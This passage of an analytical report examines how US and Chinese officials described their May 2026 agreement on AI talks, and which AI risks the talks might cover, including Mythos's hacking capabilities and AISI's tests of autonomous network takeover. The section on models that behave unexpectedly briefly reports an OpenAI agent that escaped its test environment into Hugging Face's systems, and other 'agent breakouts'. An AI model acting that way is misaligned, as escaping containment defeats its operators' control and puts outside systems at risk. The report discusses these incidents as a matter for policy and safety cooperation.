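The choice had a drawback. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts the Treasury among nine American agencies and offices with something to contribute on frontier AI. It argues that, in both countries, political authority and expertise in testing models often belong to different people. Bessent had the authority to talk to Beijing, but he did not control everything Beijing might want to discuss. When Kernen asked about a report that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, Bessent said this was "news to me" and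 a matter for the Commerce Department.

Bessent did not get a formal AI title later either. In September, *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) described him as a frontrunner for a new post overseeing AI policy. Three days later, Trump said Bessent would stay at the Treasury, according to *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (The Straits Times, 2026).

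### Pete Hegseth's account

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, described a weaker commitment on 30 May. He had travelled to Beijing with Trump and said he had listened to hours of conversations there. He told reporters at the US embassy in Singapore that the two countries had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails on AI together (Mitchell 2026, *Hegseth*). Bessent had presented the protocol as something the governments would set up, but by Hegseth's account they had not yet decided whether to do anything of the kind.

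The key word, "whether", comes from Mitchell's summary. In the remarks she quotes, Hegseth called talks about guardrails "productive between two strong countries" and added that it was "our job to run the fastest". He did not say what the guardrails would be. Like Bessent, he wanted the United States to keep its advantage during the talks.

Both accounts can be true if Trump and Xi agreed only to talk, and Bessent described what he hoped the talks would produce. That would also fit China's 19 May statement, in which it promised a dialogue but no particular result. If the accounts conflict, Hegseth's is the safer one to rely on for what the presidents agreed in Beijing, because it doesn't depend on any commitment beyond the one both governments confirmed.

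## What did Donald Trump say he had discussed with Xi?

Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. He told reporters this on his aircraft on 15 May, the day after Bessent's announcement, and did not name any measures. He mentioned AI again several times before Xi's visit in September, mostly to say that the United States was ahead of China.

### On Air Force One

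Trump spoke to reporters on Air Force One on the way to Anchorage, Alaska. *Remarks in an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One* (2026), the official record from the Office of the Federal Register, lists AI as one of about thirty subjects. Most of the questions were about Iran and Taiwan.

When a reporter asked what he wanted to get done on AI, Trump replied that the United States was "leading by a lot", with China second and "very strong". Then he made the remark about guardrails. He began to say something about Xi, but a reporter interrupted to ask what kind of guardrails he meant. He said he meant the standard ones "that we talk about all the time". He praised AI's uses in medicine and the military, admitted that it had "some drawbacks", and added, "we probably will. We're going to work together." In under a minute he had gone from "possibly" to "probably" to saying outright that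 the two countries would work together, but he did not say on what.

A reporter then suggested an answer: "So biological, nuclear, cyber?" Trump replied "Could be, yeah. Could be", according to Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026), a transcript taken from the service CQ Factbase. CNN (2026), which broadcast the exchange, has only "Yes" in its transcript, but labels it a rush version that may change. The longer answer is more likely to be right, since a hurried transcriber would be more likely to shorten a reply than invent one. It was evidently hard to hear in the cabin, because one transcript has the reporter mentioning "Windows" in the first question on AI and the other has "the folks", and neither makes sense.

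The reporter also asked whether the two presidents had specifically discussed those risks. Trump said they had discussed "almost everything you could discuss", except a reduction in tariffs. His answer leaves open whether he and Xi had mentioned biological weapons, nuclear weapons or hacking in connection with AI.

Some commentators nevertheless attributed the reporter's list of risks to Trump, although it was the reporter's guess and Trump's reply was noncommittal. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), a commentary for the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, included the three risks among the topics Trump said he had discussed with Xi. New India Abroad's *Trump reveals broad Xi talks on Taiwan, AI* (2026) also reported that Trump had suggested cooperating against biological, nuclear and cyber threats. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing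 saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* was more careful, noting that the two governments had not agreed on the record what "standard guardrails" would cover.

### The two Fox interviews

Trump had already discussed guardrails that morning in Beijing, in an interview with Bret Baier of Fox News at the Four Seasons Hotel. Fox broadcast it in the American evening, after the remarks from the plane. Baier asked whether there was any agreement on guardrails "so that AI doesn't go crazy, take over the world", a different danger from Bessent's.

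Trump said, "Well, we talked about it", according to Senate Democrats' *Bret Baier Interviews Donald Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026). He then spent most of his answer on the American lead and on his decision to let AI companies build their own power plants. Baier pressed him on whether there would be some "buy-in" for guardrails. Trump thought there could be, but said it was hard for two competitors to agree on them: "It really doesn't work that way too much." After praising AI's promise in medicine, he added that "we want to have some guardrails".

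The two statements are compatible. Trump may have wanted guardrails in general but doubted that rivals could set them up together. He didn't say whom he meant by "we", so he may instead have wanted them only for the United States.

Trump also told Baier that he and Xi had talked about the American lead "last night", the evening of Xi's banquet. He said Xi was "very surprised" at how well the United States had done, because China had started with a "gigantic lead". Trump gave no other indication of when they had talked about AI. The interview therefore took place on Friday and could not cover anything the two said later that day. Trump probably gave it before his visit to Zhongnanhai, because he talks about the banquet but does not mention the visit. Friday's private meeting might explain why he sounded more hopeful on the plane, but he never said so.

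Sean Hannity, also of Fox News, had interviewed Trump on Thursday 14 May, between the visit to the Temple of Heaven and the banquet. Senate Democrats' *Sean Hannity Interviews President Trump in Beijing for Fox News* (2026) contains nothing about AI. Hannity did not ask about it, but he gave Trump several chances to raise it, inviting him to describe the meeting in his own words and asking what Xi wanted from the United States. Trump talked about Boeing aircraft, soybeans, oil and Iran. He mentioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang only as one of the executives in the room.

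If the presidents first talked about AI at the banquet, they had not yet done so when Trump spoke to Hannity. But Bessent was talking that afternoon as if discussions were under way. Either officials had discussed AI before the presidents did, or Trump did not think it worth mentioning.

### Trump and Bessent compared

| | Bessent on CNBC, 14 May | Trump on Fox News, 15 May | Trump on the plane, 15 May |
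|---|---|---|---|
| How firm was the plan? | The two countries "are going to start talking" and will set up a protocol | There "could be" some agreement, but competition makes it hard | "Possibly working together", then "we probably will" |
| What would it cover? | Best practices to keep AI models from non-state actors | "Some guardrails" | "The standard guardrails" |
| How far ahead was the United States? | China is "substantially behind us" | "By a lot" | "By a lot", with China "very strong" |

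The two men agreed only about the lead. Trump did not mention a protocol or non-state actors in his remarks on AI from the trip. His "possibly" is closer to the weaker account Pete Hegseth gave two weeks later.

Bessent argued that the American lead in AI made talks possible, while Trump told Baier that competition got in the way of guardrails. They may have been talking about different kinds of agreement. Bessent's protocol targeted third parties, so two competitors could both accept it. Baier had asked about AI getting out of control, and guardrails against that would probably require each country to restrain its own developers. A government that wants to stay ahead has much more reason to resist the second kind of agreement. But Trump never drew this distinction himself, and the word "guardrails" could cover both.

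When Trump mentioned guardrails "that we talk about all the time", he may have meant the debate in Washington. His administration was preparing an order on AI and cybersecurity that week. NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had also just arranged to test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. If Trump was thinking of such measures, "standard" described American practice, and he had no evident basis for assuming that Xi understood the word the same way.

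### How far to trust the unscripted remarks

Trump and Xi probably talked about AI. Trump said so twice on 15 May, and China's statement of 19 May supports his account.

Trump's remarks do not show whether Xi proposed guardrails, accepted them or merely listened. Trump seemed about to describe Xi's attitude to guardrails only once, in a sentence he did not finish. When he did describe Xi's side of the conversation, to Baier and again the following week, he said how impressed Xi was with American progress.

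Just before the questions on AI, Trump said that Nvidia's H200 chips "didn't come up" with Xi and then, in the same answer, that they did. According to Fudan University, Trade Representative Greer had said the day before that chip controls were "not a major topic". So a single remark from Trump that he and Xi talked about a subject is weak evidence that they discussed it seriously.

Trump's account also covered only his own conversations. He told reporters that tariffs had not come up between him and Xi, but China announced the next day that the two sides would discuss matching tariff cuts. Officials had evidently dealt with tariffs without the presidents, and they could have done the same with AI. In that case, Bessent would have known more about the plan than Trump did.

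Still, Trump did not describe everything as a deal. He gave a number for aircraft, 200, which the White House later put in its list of results. But when a reporter on the plane asked what Xi had committed to on nuclear weapons, Trump answered, "I don't want to say anybody committed". Since he distinguished a purchase from an "understanding" and liked to advertise his deals, his "possibly" on AI probably means that he had no commitment to report.

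Trump also said on the plane that he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had responded by talking about American attacks on China. CSIS took this to suggest that Xi had turned the conversation away from China's own hacking. The reporter had asked about the two governments' operations against each other, and neither he nor Trump mentioned AI, so Trump's answer is not evidence that the presidents discussed AI-assisted hacking.

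### The American lead and the postponed order

Trump next spoke about the conversation on 21 May, at an Oval Office event on refrigerants. He had just called off the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order set out a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release, according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). Lawfare reported that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington.

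Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" and that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. A reporter then asked whether he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi. "Yes. I did", Trump replied, and immediately added that Xi "acknowledges how well we're doing" (Senate Democrats, *President Trump Announces New EPA Rules on Refrigerants*, 2026).

This was his clearest confirmation that safeguards had come up, although it was the reporter who used that word. It is also unclear whether Trump was quoting Xi when he said that "the two countries are fighting for it". The Senate Democrats' transcript presents the remark as Trump's own, while NTD quotes him as attributing it to Xi.

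The postponement is better evidence of Trump's priorities than his answer is. He had hesitated over a voluntary arrangement between American companies and their own government because it might slow the companies down. A joint arrangement with China would have faced the same objection, and probably a stronger one. But the White House did release a version of the order on 2 June, and it kept a voluntary framework for sharing models.

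After Trump signed the order, his former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at only "six to nine months", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. Both men had a motive for their descriptions. Trump was praising his own record, and Sacks, who was arguing against strict regulation, had reason to make the lead sound fragile.

On 5 June, again on Air Force One, Trump suggested letting the American public share in AI companies' success. He thought people would like AI better that way, and said the United States was leading everybody and "we want to keep it that way", according to CEOInterviews' *Donald Trump on AI companies* (2026).

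Later that month his government barred foreign countries, and foreign nationals in the United States, from using Anthropic's most advanced models after Amazon reported a vulnerability. This controlled who could use powerful models without any agreement with China. In an interview that Axios (2026) published on 19 June, Trump said he had perhaps seen Anthropic as a national security threat a week earlier, but no longer did. He said he didn't want to shut the company down, because the United States was beating China. "I was with President Xi. We talked about it", he said, adding that "we're beating China by a lot". "It" could mean AI safety, but in context it more likely means the race with China. He also promised to find "the bad" in AI and stop it, but gave China no part in doing so.

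Trump first linked the Beijing conversation to a future one on 23 July, when he said that he and Xi had talked about AI in Beijing and that "we'll be talking about it again" during Xi's 24 September visit, Bogage and Ward reported for Reuters. Two days earlier, news had emerged that officials from both countries planned to hold AI talks before the visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Trump's remark is consistent with that plan but doesn't include an agenda for the talks.

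By then the White House had finished a voluntary framework for testing how dangerous frontier models could be in cyberattacks. Officials met AI companies on 4 August to discuss it (Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (2026)). The framework could have given American negotiators something concrete to show China's, but Trump's recorded remarks on China that month were again about the AI race. He told his former lawyer Michael Cohen that "we're leading China in AI by a lot" (the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*). At a White House event for technology and finance executives, he said the US was "way ahead of number two" but that he never wanted to underestimate China (IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026)).

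He was also less definite about the September meeting than he had been in July. Newsquawk's *US President Trump on China's President Xi visit* reported him as now saying that he and Xi would "probably talk about AI". On the morning of the visit, he said he expected AI to be a big topic but wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

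## What did China say it had agreed to?

China said that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced this in two sentences at a regular press briefing on 19 May 2026 and did not commit China to anything more specific.

### The answer of 19 May

A reporter from CCTV, China's state television broadcaster, asked Guo to comment on reports that the two sides had discussed AI regulation at the summit and agreed to "have dialogue and cooperation".

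Guo said the two heads of state had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to "launch government-to-government dialogue on AI", according to the English transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also said that, as "two leading AI powers", China and the United States needed to work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, so that it would do more for social progress and the common welfare of the international community. Nobody asked a follow-up question.

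Guo did not accept everything in the CCTV reporter's question. The reporter mentioned regulation, but Guo used "governance", a broader word that can also cover voluntary standards. The reporter also said the two sides had agreed to cooperate. Guo said the two countries needed to work together, but he described only the dialogue as something the presidents had agreed to.

The ministry's English version of his answer differs slightly from those of Xinhua and CGTN (2026), the international arm of Chinese state television. The newsletter Geopolitechs published its own version in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

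| | What the presidents agreed to do | What AI should serve |
|---|---|---|
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" | "social progress and the common welfare of the international community" |
| Xinhua | "hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue" | "the progress of human civilization and common welfare of the international community" |
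| CGTN | "launch an intergovernmental dialogue" | "human progress and the common good of the international community" |
| Geopolitechs | "launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI" | "the progress of human civilization and the common well-being of the international community" |

The only difference that might matter is between "launch" and "hold". "Launch" suggests something new, while governments can also "hold" another round of talks begun earlier. The Chinese wording does not settle the question. *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 每经网, links to the site's own report of 19 May, which used the verb *kaizhan* (开展) in its headline. The verb can mean either "launch" or "carry out". Chinese also has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "dialogue" and "a dialogue".

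The name of the talks was not new either. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), about the Geneva meeting that year, used almost the same name as CGTN did in 2026. Beijing could therefore treat the 2026 talks as the second meeting of an existing dialogue.

None of the four versions contains the word "mechanism", which would normally mean regular meetings with fixed participants. The South China Morning Post used the word in June, when it called the result a "government-level dialogue mechanism". Guo had promised talks but had not said how often officials would meet.

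### What Guo left out

Guo did not mention non-state actors, a protocol or best practices, which were the main elements of Bessent's announcement, and he did not use the words "risk" or "safety". He gave no date for the first meeting and did not name the Chinese agency that would lead it.

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Guo was confirming Bessent's earlier remarks. Guo confirmed that there would be talks, but he neither repeated nor rejected what Bessent had said about their purpose. His silence is weak evidence that Beijing objected to discussing criminals and terrorists, but it means that only American statements supported Bessent's description of the agenda.

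Guo's answer was normal for China at such an early stage, and even a little fuller than usual. The announcement after Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023 also came before any detailed planning, and Xinhua's report that day gave no purpose for the talks. The ministry was more specific before the Geneva meeting, when it announced the date, the city and the subjects, which were the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". But by then officials had had six months to prepare.

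Guo's wording also suggests how Beijing wanted to present the talks. His "two leading AI powers" resembles Bessent's "two A.I. superpowers", but Guo didn't rank the countries, while Bessent had added that China was substantially behind and that the American lead made the talks possible. Guo also mentioned development alongside governance, and put it first. Bessent's protocol was a restriction, but a dialogue that also covered development could include China's complaints about American restrictions on its AI industry, as the Geneva meeting had.

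### The five days before

Between 14 and 18 May, the Chinese government published a good deal about the summit but did not announce the AI dialogue. Neither its readouts of the presidents' two main meetings nor Foreign Minister Wang Yi's long briefing on the results mentioned AI.

Guo held his first press briefing of the week on Thursday 14 May, after the formal talks. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 14, 2026* (2026), the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records questions about Iran, beef, Taiwan and the role of Trump's son Eric, but none about AI. The reporters had probably not heard Bessent's remarks yet, because CNBC broadcast them in the evening Beijing time, at breakfast time in New York, and the ministry posted its transcript at 18:48.

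Guo said Xi had called for wider exchanges in areas such as trade and agriculture. The Shanghai magazine Xinmin Weekly (2026) quoted a longer list of such fields that does not include AI, even though Xi had named AI as a promising field for cooperation when he met Trump in Busan seven months earlier. On Friday the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, gave its whole front page to Xi's meetings with Trump. *New Framework for Old Frictions as Xi Meets Trump in Beijing* (2026), from Tracking People's Daily, recorded that the newspaper's main report was the readout of Thursday's talks.

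Bessent's announcement was public by Friday's briefing, but when a Japanese reporter asked about AI, Guo replied with one sentence about what "all parties" should do and did not mention the United States. When The New York Times asked whether the leaders had discussed export controls on chips, he said only that China had explained its "principled position" many times.

But Guo was just as evasive about other subjects on 15 May. Reporters also asked him about 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases, American oil and rare earths, and he confirmed none of them, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript. The Commerce Ministry confirmed an arrangement on aircraft the next day. Guo's refusal to confirm anything on AI is therefore poor evidence that AI was a particular problem.

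On Monday 18 May, CCTV asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about the White House's list of results. Guo answered that the presidents had planned further contacts on diplomacy, trade, military relations, law enforcement and "other fields" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026*, 2026). AI may have been one of the "other fields". The White House had left it off the list, so Guo had no particular reason to bring it up in his answer. He confirmed the AI dialogue the next day.

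The ministry may have delayed because it needed time to clear the wording. The delay also suggests that the two sides had not settled an announcement before the summit, since in 2023, when they had, Xinhua announced the agreement with Biden on the day of the summit, American time. Beijing may also have been deciding who would run the talks, as it had not named a counterpart for Bessent a week before the 2026 summit.

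Reluctance is a third possibility, but it fits badly with what a source told Reuters before the summit, that Beijing had itself proposed a formal mechanism. It also fits badly with the fact that China, though it took five days, formally announced the dialogue before the United States did. When Geopolitechs wrote about Guo's answer, the White House had still made no formal announcement, and Trump and Bessent had confirmed the dialogue only in interviews and remarks to reporters.

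### Xie Feng and the People's Daily

Other official Chinese statements from around the summit were more open about the dangers of AI. The fullest came from Xie Feng, China's ambassador to the United States, in an interview he gave to Newsweek on 5 May, published a week later. O'Connor (2026), in *China Ambassador Talks Trump Visit, Iran War and ‘Chinamaxxing’*, asked him whether he expected cooperation, competition or confrontation over AI. Xie said it was natural for the two countries to compete, but that they should engage in "a race to the top", put equal emphasis on development and security, and "check brakes before setting off".

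Concordia AI, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, understood this as a call for a race to the top on safety. It thought the remarks left room for a wider range of safety issues than the one Bessent had named. The image of the brakes supports that reading. "Race to the top" is less clear, because earlier in the interview Xie had compared economic competition in general to a track-and-field race, not a boxing match. He may have meant only that both countries should compete by improving themselves. "Security" is also ambiguous, since the usual Chinese term, *anquan*, covers both safety and security.

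In the same answer, Xie criticised American policy, saying the world did not want an "Iron Curtain" in AI or "attempts at technological enclosure". He presumably meant export controls, although he did not name them. The state-run China Daily's report on the interview, Zhao (2026), *Envoy*, quoted these lines and his hope that AI would become a "new frontier" for cooperation, but left out his remarks about the brakes and the race to the top.

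Xie also told Newsweek that the two governments had held two rounds of dialogue on AI. He gave no dates, and other accounts record only the Geneva meeting. He may have been counting the second round that never took place.

An ambassador speaks for his government, so the interview is good evidence of what Beijing was prepared to discuss. But he gave it nine days before the summit, so it cannot show what Xi and Trump agreed to there.

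The People's Daily came closer to the American concern with risk. Just before the summit, according to Concordia AI, it described climate change and "increasingly apparent" AI safety risks as challenges that China and the United States shared. Guo did not repeat that language on 19 May, although the party's own newspaper had already printed it, and spoke only of development and governance.

In June the paper returned to the subject with a commentary that the South China Morning Post called one of Beijing's clearest accounts of how AI fitted into relations with the United States. It repeated Xie's phrase about an AI Iron Curtain and argued that the two countries could compete and cooperate in AI at the same time. On 25 June, five weeks after Guo's answer, People's Daily Online (2026) repeated his account of the agreement almost word for word. It used the promised dialogue as an argument against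 American criticism, complaining that American institutions, technology companies and politicians were smearing China's AI industry "despite this consensus".

### "A constructive relationship of strategic stability"

Beijing's main political result from the summit was the phrase "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which Xi proposed as a goal for the two countries. Both governments included strategic stability in their accounts of what the presidents had agreed. Guo said on 14 May that the idea would guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", which roughly covers the rest of Trump's term.

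China gives "strategic stability" a much broader meaning than the usual one in arms control, which is that neither of two nuclear powers has a reason to strike first. Guo explained it in four parts: cooperation should be the mainstay of the relationship, competition should stay "within proper limits", differences should be manageable, and both sides should be able to expect peace. The next day Wang Yi added the conditions that the two countries keep to their three joint communiqués, the documents on which their diplomatic relations rest, and respect each other's political systems, core interests and right to development.

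An AI dialogue fits easily into this, because the talks would be a form of cooperation and might also set some limits on competition. But Guo did not define "proper limits", and the two governments were likely to disagree about them. Chinese officials could argue that American chip controls went beyond proper competition and interfered with China's right to development, while American officials regarded the controls as a matter of national security.

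Chinese specialists had linked AI to the phrase before Guo explained it. On 13 May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay that named AI as an area where the two countries needed "constructive strategic stability". According to Concordia AI, the essay used Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how quickly the risks were growing. The date suggests the phrase was circulating in Beijing before the presidents met. After the summit, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) also discussed AI in the context of the new vision.

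On 28 September, Guo said that communicating with the United States through the AI dialogue and other channels was a natural part of building the relationship of strategic stability, 每经网 reported. Guo himself had not made that connection on 19 May. By September, the official phrase also included "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In the September answer, he repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

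Treating the dialogue as part of the wider relationship gave Beijing a reason to continue it even if the technical results were poor. Geopolitechs saw the same approach in 2024, when China put its Foreign Ministry's North America department in charge of the Geneva talks and treated them, much like climate talks, as a way to support the relationship. But a dispute about something else can end such talks. China suspended its climate talks with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Xi's warning over Taiwan at the Beijing summit suggests the AI dialogue could be vulnerable in the same way.

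## Which AI risks could the talks cover?

At the Beijing summit, neither government published an agenda for the AI talks. Their July announcement that officials would meet did not include one either, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. Most suggestions for topics came from the American side. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua University centre that runs the long-standing Track 2 talks with Brookings, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Beijing had not publicly set out its objectives and so left the United States to shape much of the agenda.

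Misuse by non-state actors was the topic with the firmest official backing. Before the trip, Treasury officials signalled that the presidents would discuss "security and threats from nonstate actors", according to Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, and Bessent then announced his protocol. The Wall Street Journal's longer list of risks came from unnamed sources. The Decoder and Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit* both relayed the list, but The Wire China noted after the summit that nobody had officially confirmed it.

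| Risk | Who named it for the talks |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks by non-state actors | Treasury officials and Bessent (non-state actors in general); the Wall Street Journal |
| Biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors | A reporter on Trump's plane, to whom Trump replied "Could be" |
| Models that behave unexpectedly or escape control | The Wall Street Journal; Bret Baier of Fox News, in a question to Trump |
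| Autonomous weapons | The Wall Street Journal |
| AI in nuclear command | The reporter on the plane, who said only "nuclear"; American and Chinese scholars |
| Accidents mistaken for attacks | US officials before the trip, who wanted a channel to avoid conflicts over advanced models; American and Chinese experts in September |

### Anthropic's Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. In the preceding weeks, the company had used the model to find thousands of security flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had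 run five million times without catching it. The model could also write programs that exploited such flaws, mostly without human guidance.

Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general ability to write code and reason. That made them more worrying for governments, because any developer that built a good enough programming model would presumably get similar skills. The company expected the skills to spread soon, possibly to people who didn't care about using them safely.

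It therefore gave defenders a head start by giving access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. By July the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

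The best outside evidence of Mythos's cyber capabilities comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked Mythos to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished the task in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model averaged 16 steps. Mythos failed a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. A few weeks later, a newer version completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

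These networks were easier targets than most real ones. No staff were watching for intruders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the testers had already given the model access. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but said it could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

Some programmers thought that Anthropic had exaggerated. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, said that Mythos had found one minor flaw in curl's 178,000 lines of code, fewer than earlier AI tools had found. According to R&D World, he called the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". His experience is a reason not to assume that every program hides dozens of serious flaws. But curl is only one program, and other AI tools had already searched it. The British tests also measured a different ability, which was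 carrying out an attack from beginning to end.

Governments took notice because of the banks, whose warnings had drawn Bessent into AI policy. He advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release, according to a Los Angeles Times report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Lawder wrote that officials worried criminals or terrorists could use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue with China, but they had not seemed very interested. He thought this had changed "in the past few weeks".

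China worried about its lack of access. Chen reported that the market research firm IDC China had warned of a "generational gap" in AI defences between China and the West. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon and pose comparable risks. Anthropic therefore gave the defenders it had chosen more time by withholding Mythos, but the problem would return when another developer built a comparable model.

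Access widened over the following months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. It withdrew Fable three days later because of the US ban on foreign users. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. In October Anthropic opened its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals it had vetted, with three levels of access.

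### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

A skilled hacker can attack only so many targets at once. Chan describes how a group could use AI to run hundreds or thousands of software agents at once, each looking for weaknesses and adapting to the defences it meets. The group would then be limited by how much computing it could pay for. His example is an attack on a large utility or bank that the victim struggles to stop.

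The ability is growing quickly. AISI measures it by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete four times out of five. The institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. The measure covers only some of the skills required for a real attack, and AISI's longest tasks were too easy for the newest models, so the institute cannot say exactly how capable they are.

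Both countries have many of the weak networks that AISI had in mind. HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* reports that small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives and regional hospitals in the United States often have no security team able to use an advanced model, and that Project Glasswing did not serve them. Each country would also suffer from an attack on the other. MacCarthy and Schonander cite a warning by the scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang that an attack that shut down much of China's manufacturing could affect the world as the COVID pandemic did.

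Governments could compare how they test models for hacking ability without revealing which flaws those models have found. They could also describe attempts at misuse, including what the person asked for, the apparent aim and the kind of group behind it. Sharing details of an unrepaired flaw is riskier, because anyone who learns of it can use it. Governments could instead do what Anthropic did for flaws that still needed repair, which was to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but it can be used later to prove what the publisher knew.

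There is a similar fear that AI could give people without specialist training the expert help they would otherwise need to make biological weapons. Chan and others offer thinner evidence for this risk than for hacking. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, which found that it refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models did. This finding does not show how much the model would actually help a user once it agreed. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan, argues that the danger depends heavily on other factors, such as weak supervision of laboratories and materials that cross borders easily.

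A disease would spread beyond the country where someone released it. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote that a weapon a non-state actor developed with AI could pose "catastrophic risks to both the United States and China". R. David Edelman told Brookings that Chinese participants in unofficial talks had raised the same worry, but he wondered whether Trump and Xi could discuss anything so sensitive.

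If Qi is right, some of the most useful steps would not involve AI models. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the Brookings–Tsinghua essays, suggests screening people who want to use advanced equipment for making genetic material. Each government could do this at home and explain its methods to the other without revealing anything about its models. O'Hanlon also notes that a stricter agreement would be hard to check because biological laboratories and computers are not housed in the large, distinctive buildings that make weapons factories easier to monitor.

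### Models that behave unexpectedly

The Wall Street Journal's sources put "unexpected behaviour" on the list without explaining it. The phrase covers problems ranging in seriousness from ordinary errors to a system that pursues a task in ways its operators did not intend and cannot easily stop. Ordinary errors include invented facts, faulty code and bad advice. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that such mistakes could do catastrophic harm to a power station or water system that relied on the model.

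American officials tried to discuss the risk of runaway AI in Geneva in 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed such worries as academic. Sullivan thought extreme risks seemed less relevant to China because it was concentrating on practical uses of AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, did not believe the Chinese were as uninterested in the most advanced AI as they claimed.

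The risk became less theoretical in 2026. During a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, Xiao wrote in September. According to her, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. She presents this as an argument for international cooperation. It does show that a Chinese tool can help with an American accident, though nobody needed Beijing's permission to use the model because it was already public. The Next Web counted two such "agent breakouts" in the two months before the September summit and thought they had given the talks the agenda they lacked.

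In July, Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should set up early warning and emergency response systems and "ensure that AI is always under human control". This was much closer to the American concern than anything in the two sentences China's Foreign Ministry gave in May.

The two governments could share safety information without developers having to hand over their models or explain how they trained them. Each government could explain how it tests a model before release, what result would worry it, and how it classifies failures. After an accident, it could report what the system had permission to do, what it did instead, and how the staff stopped it. Test results are more sensitive than methods, since a rival could learn what a model can do from a high score on a hacking test.

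### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

Military AI was the hardest subject on the list. An autonomous weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The two governments risk such a weapon misjudging a target during a tense encounter, or acting too fast for officers to correct it. Small autonomous drones are also dangerous in the hands of non-state actors, as Chan notes, so military AI overlaps with Bessent's protocol.

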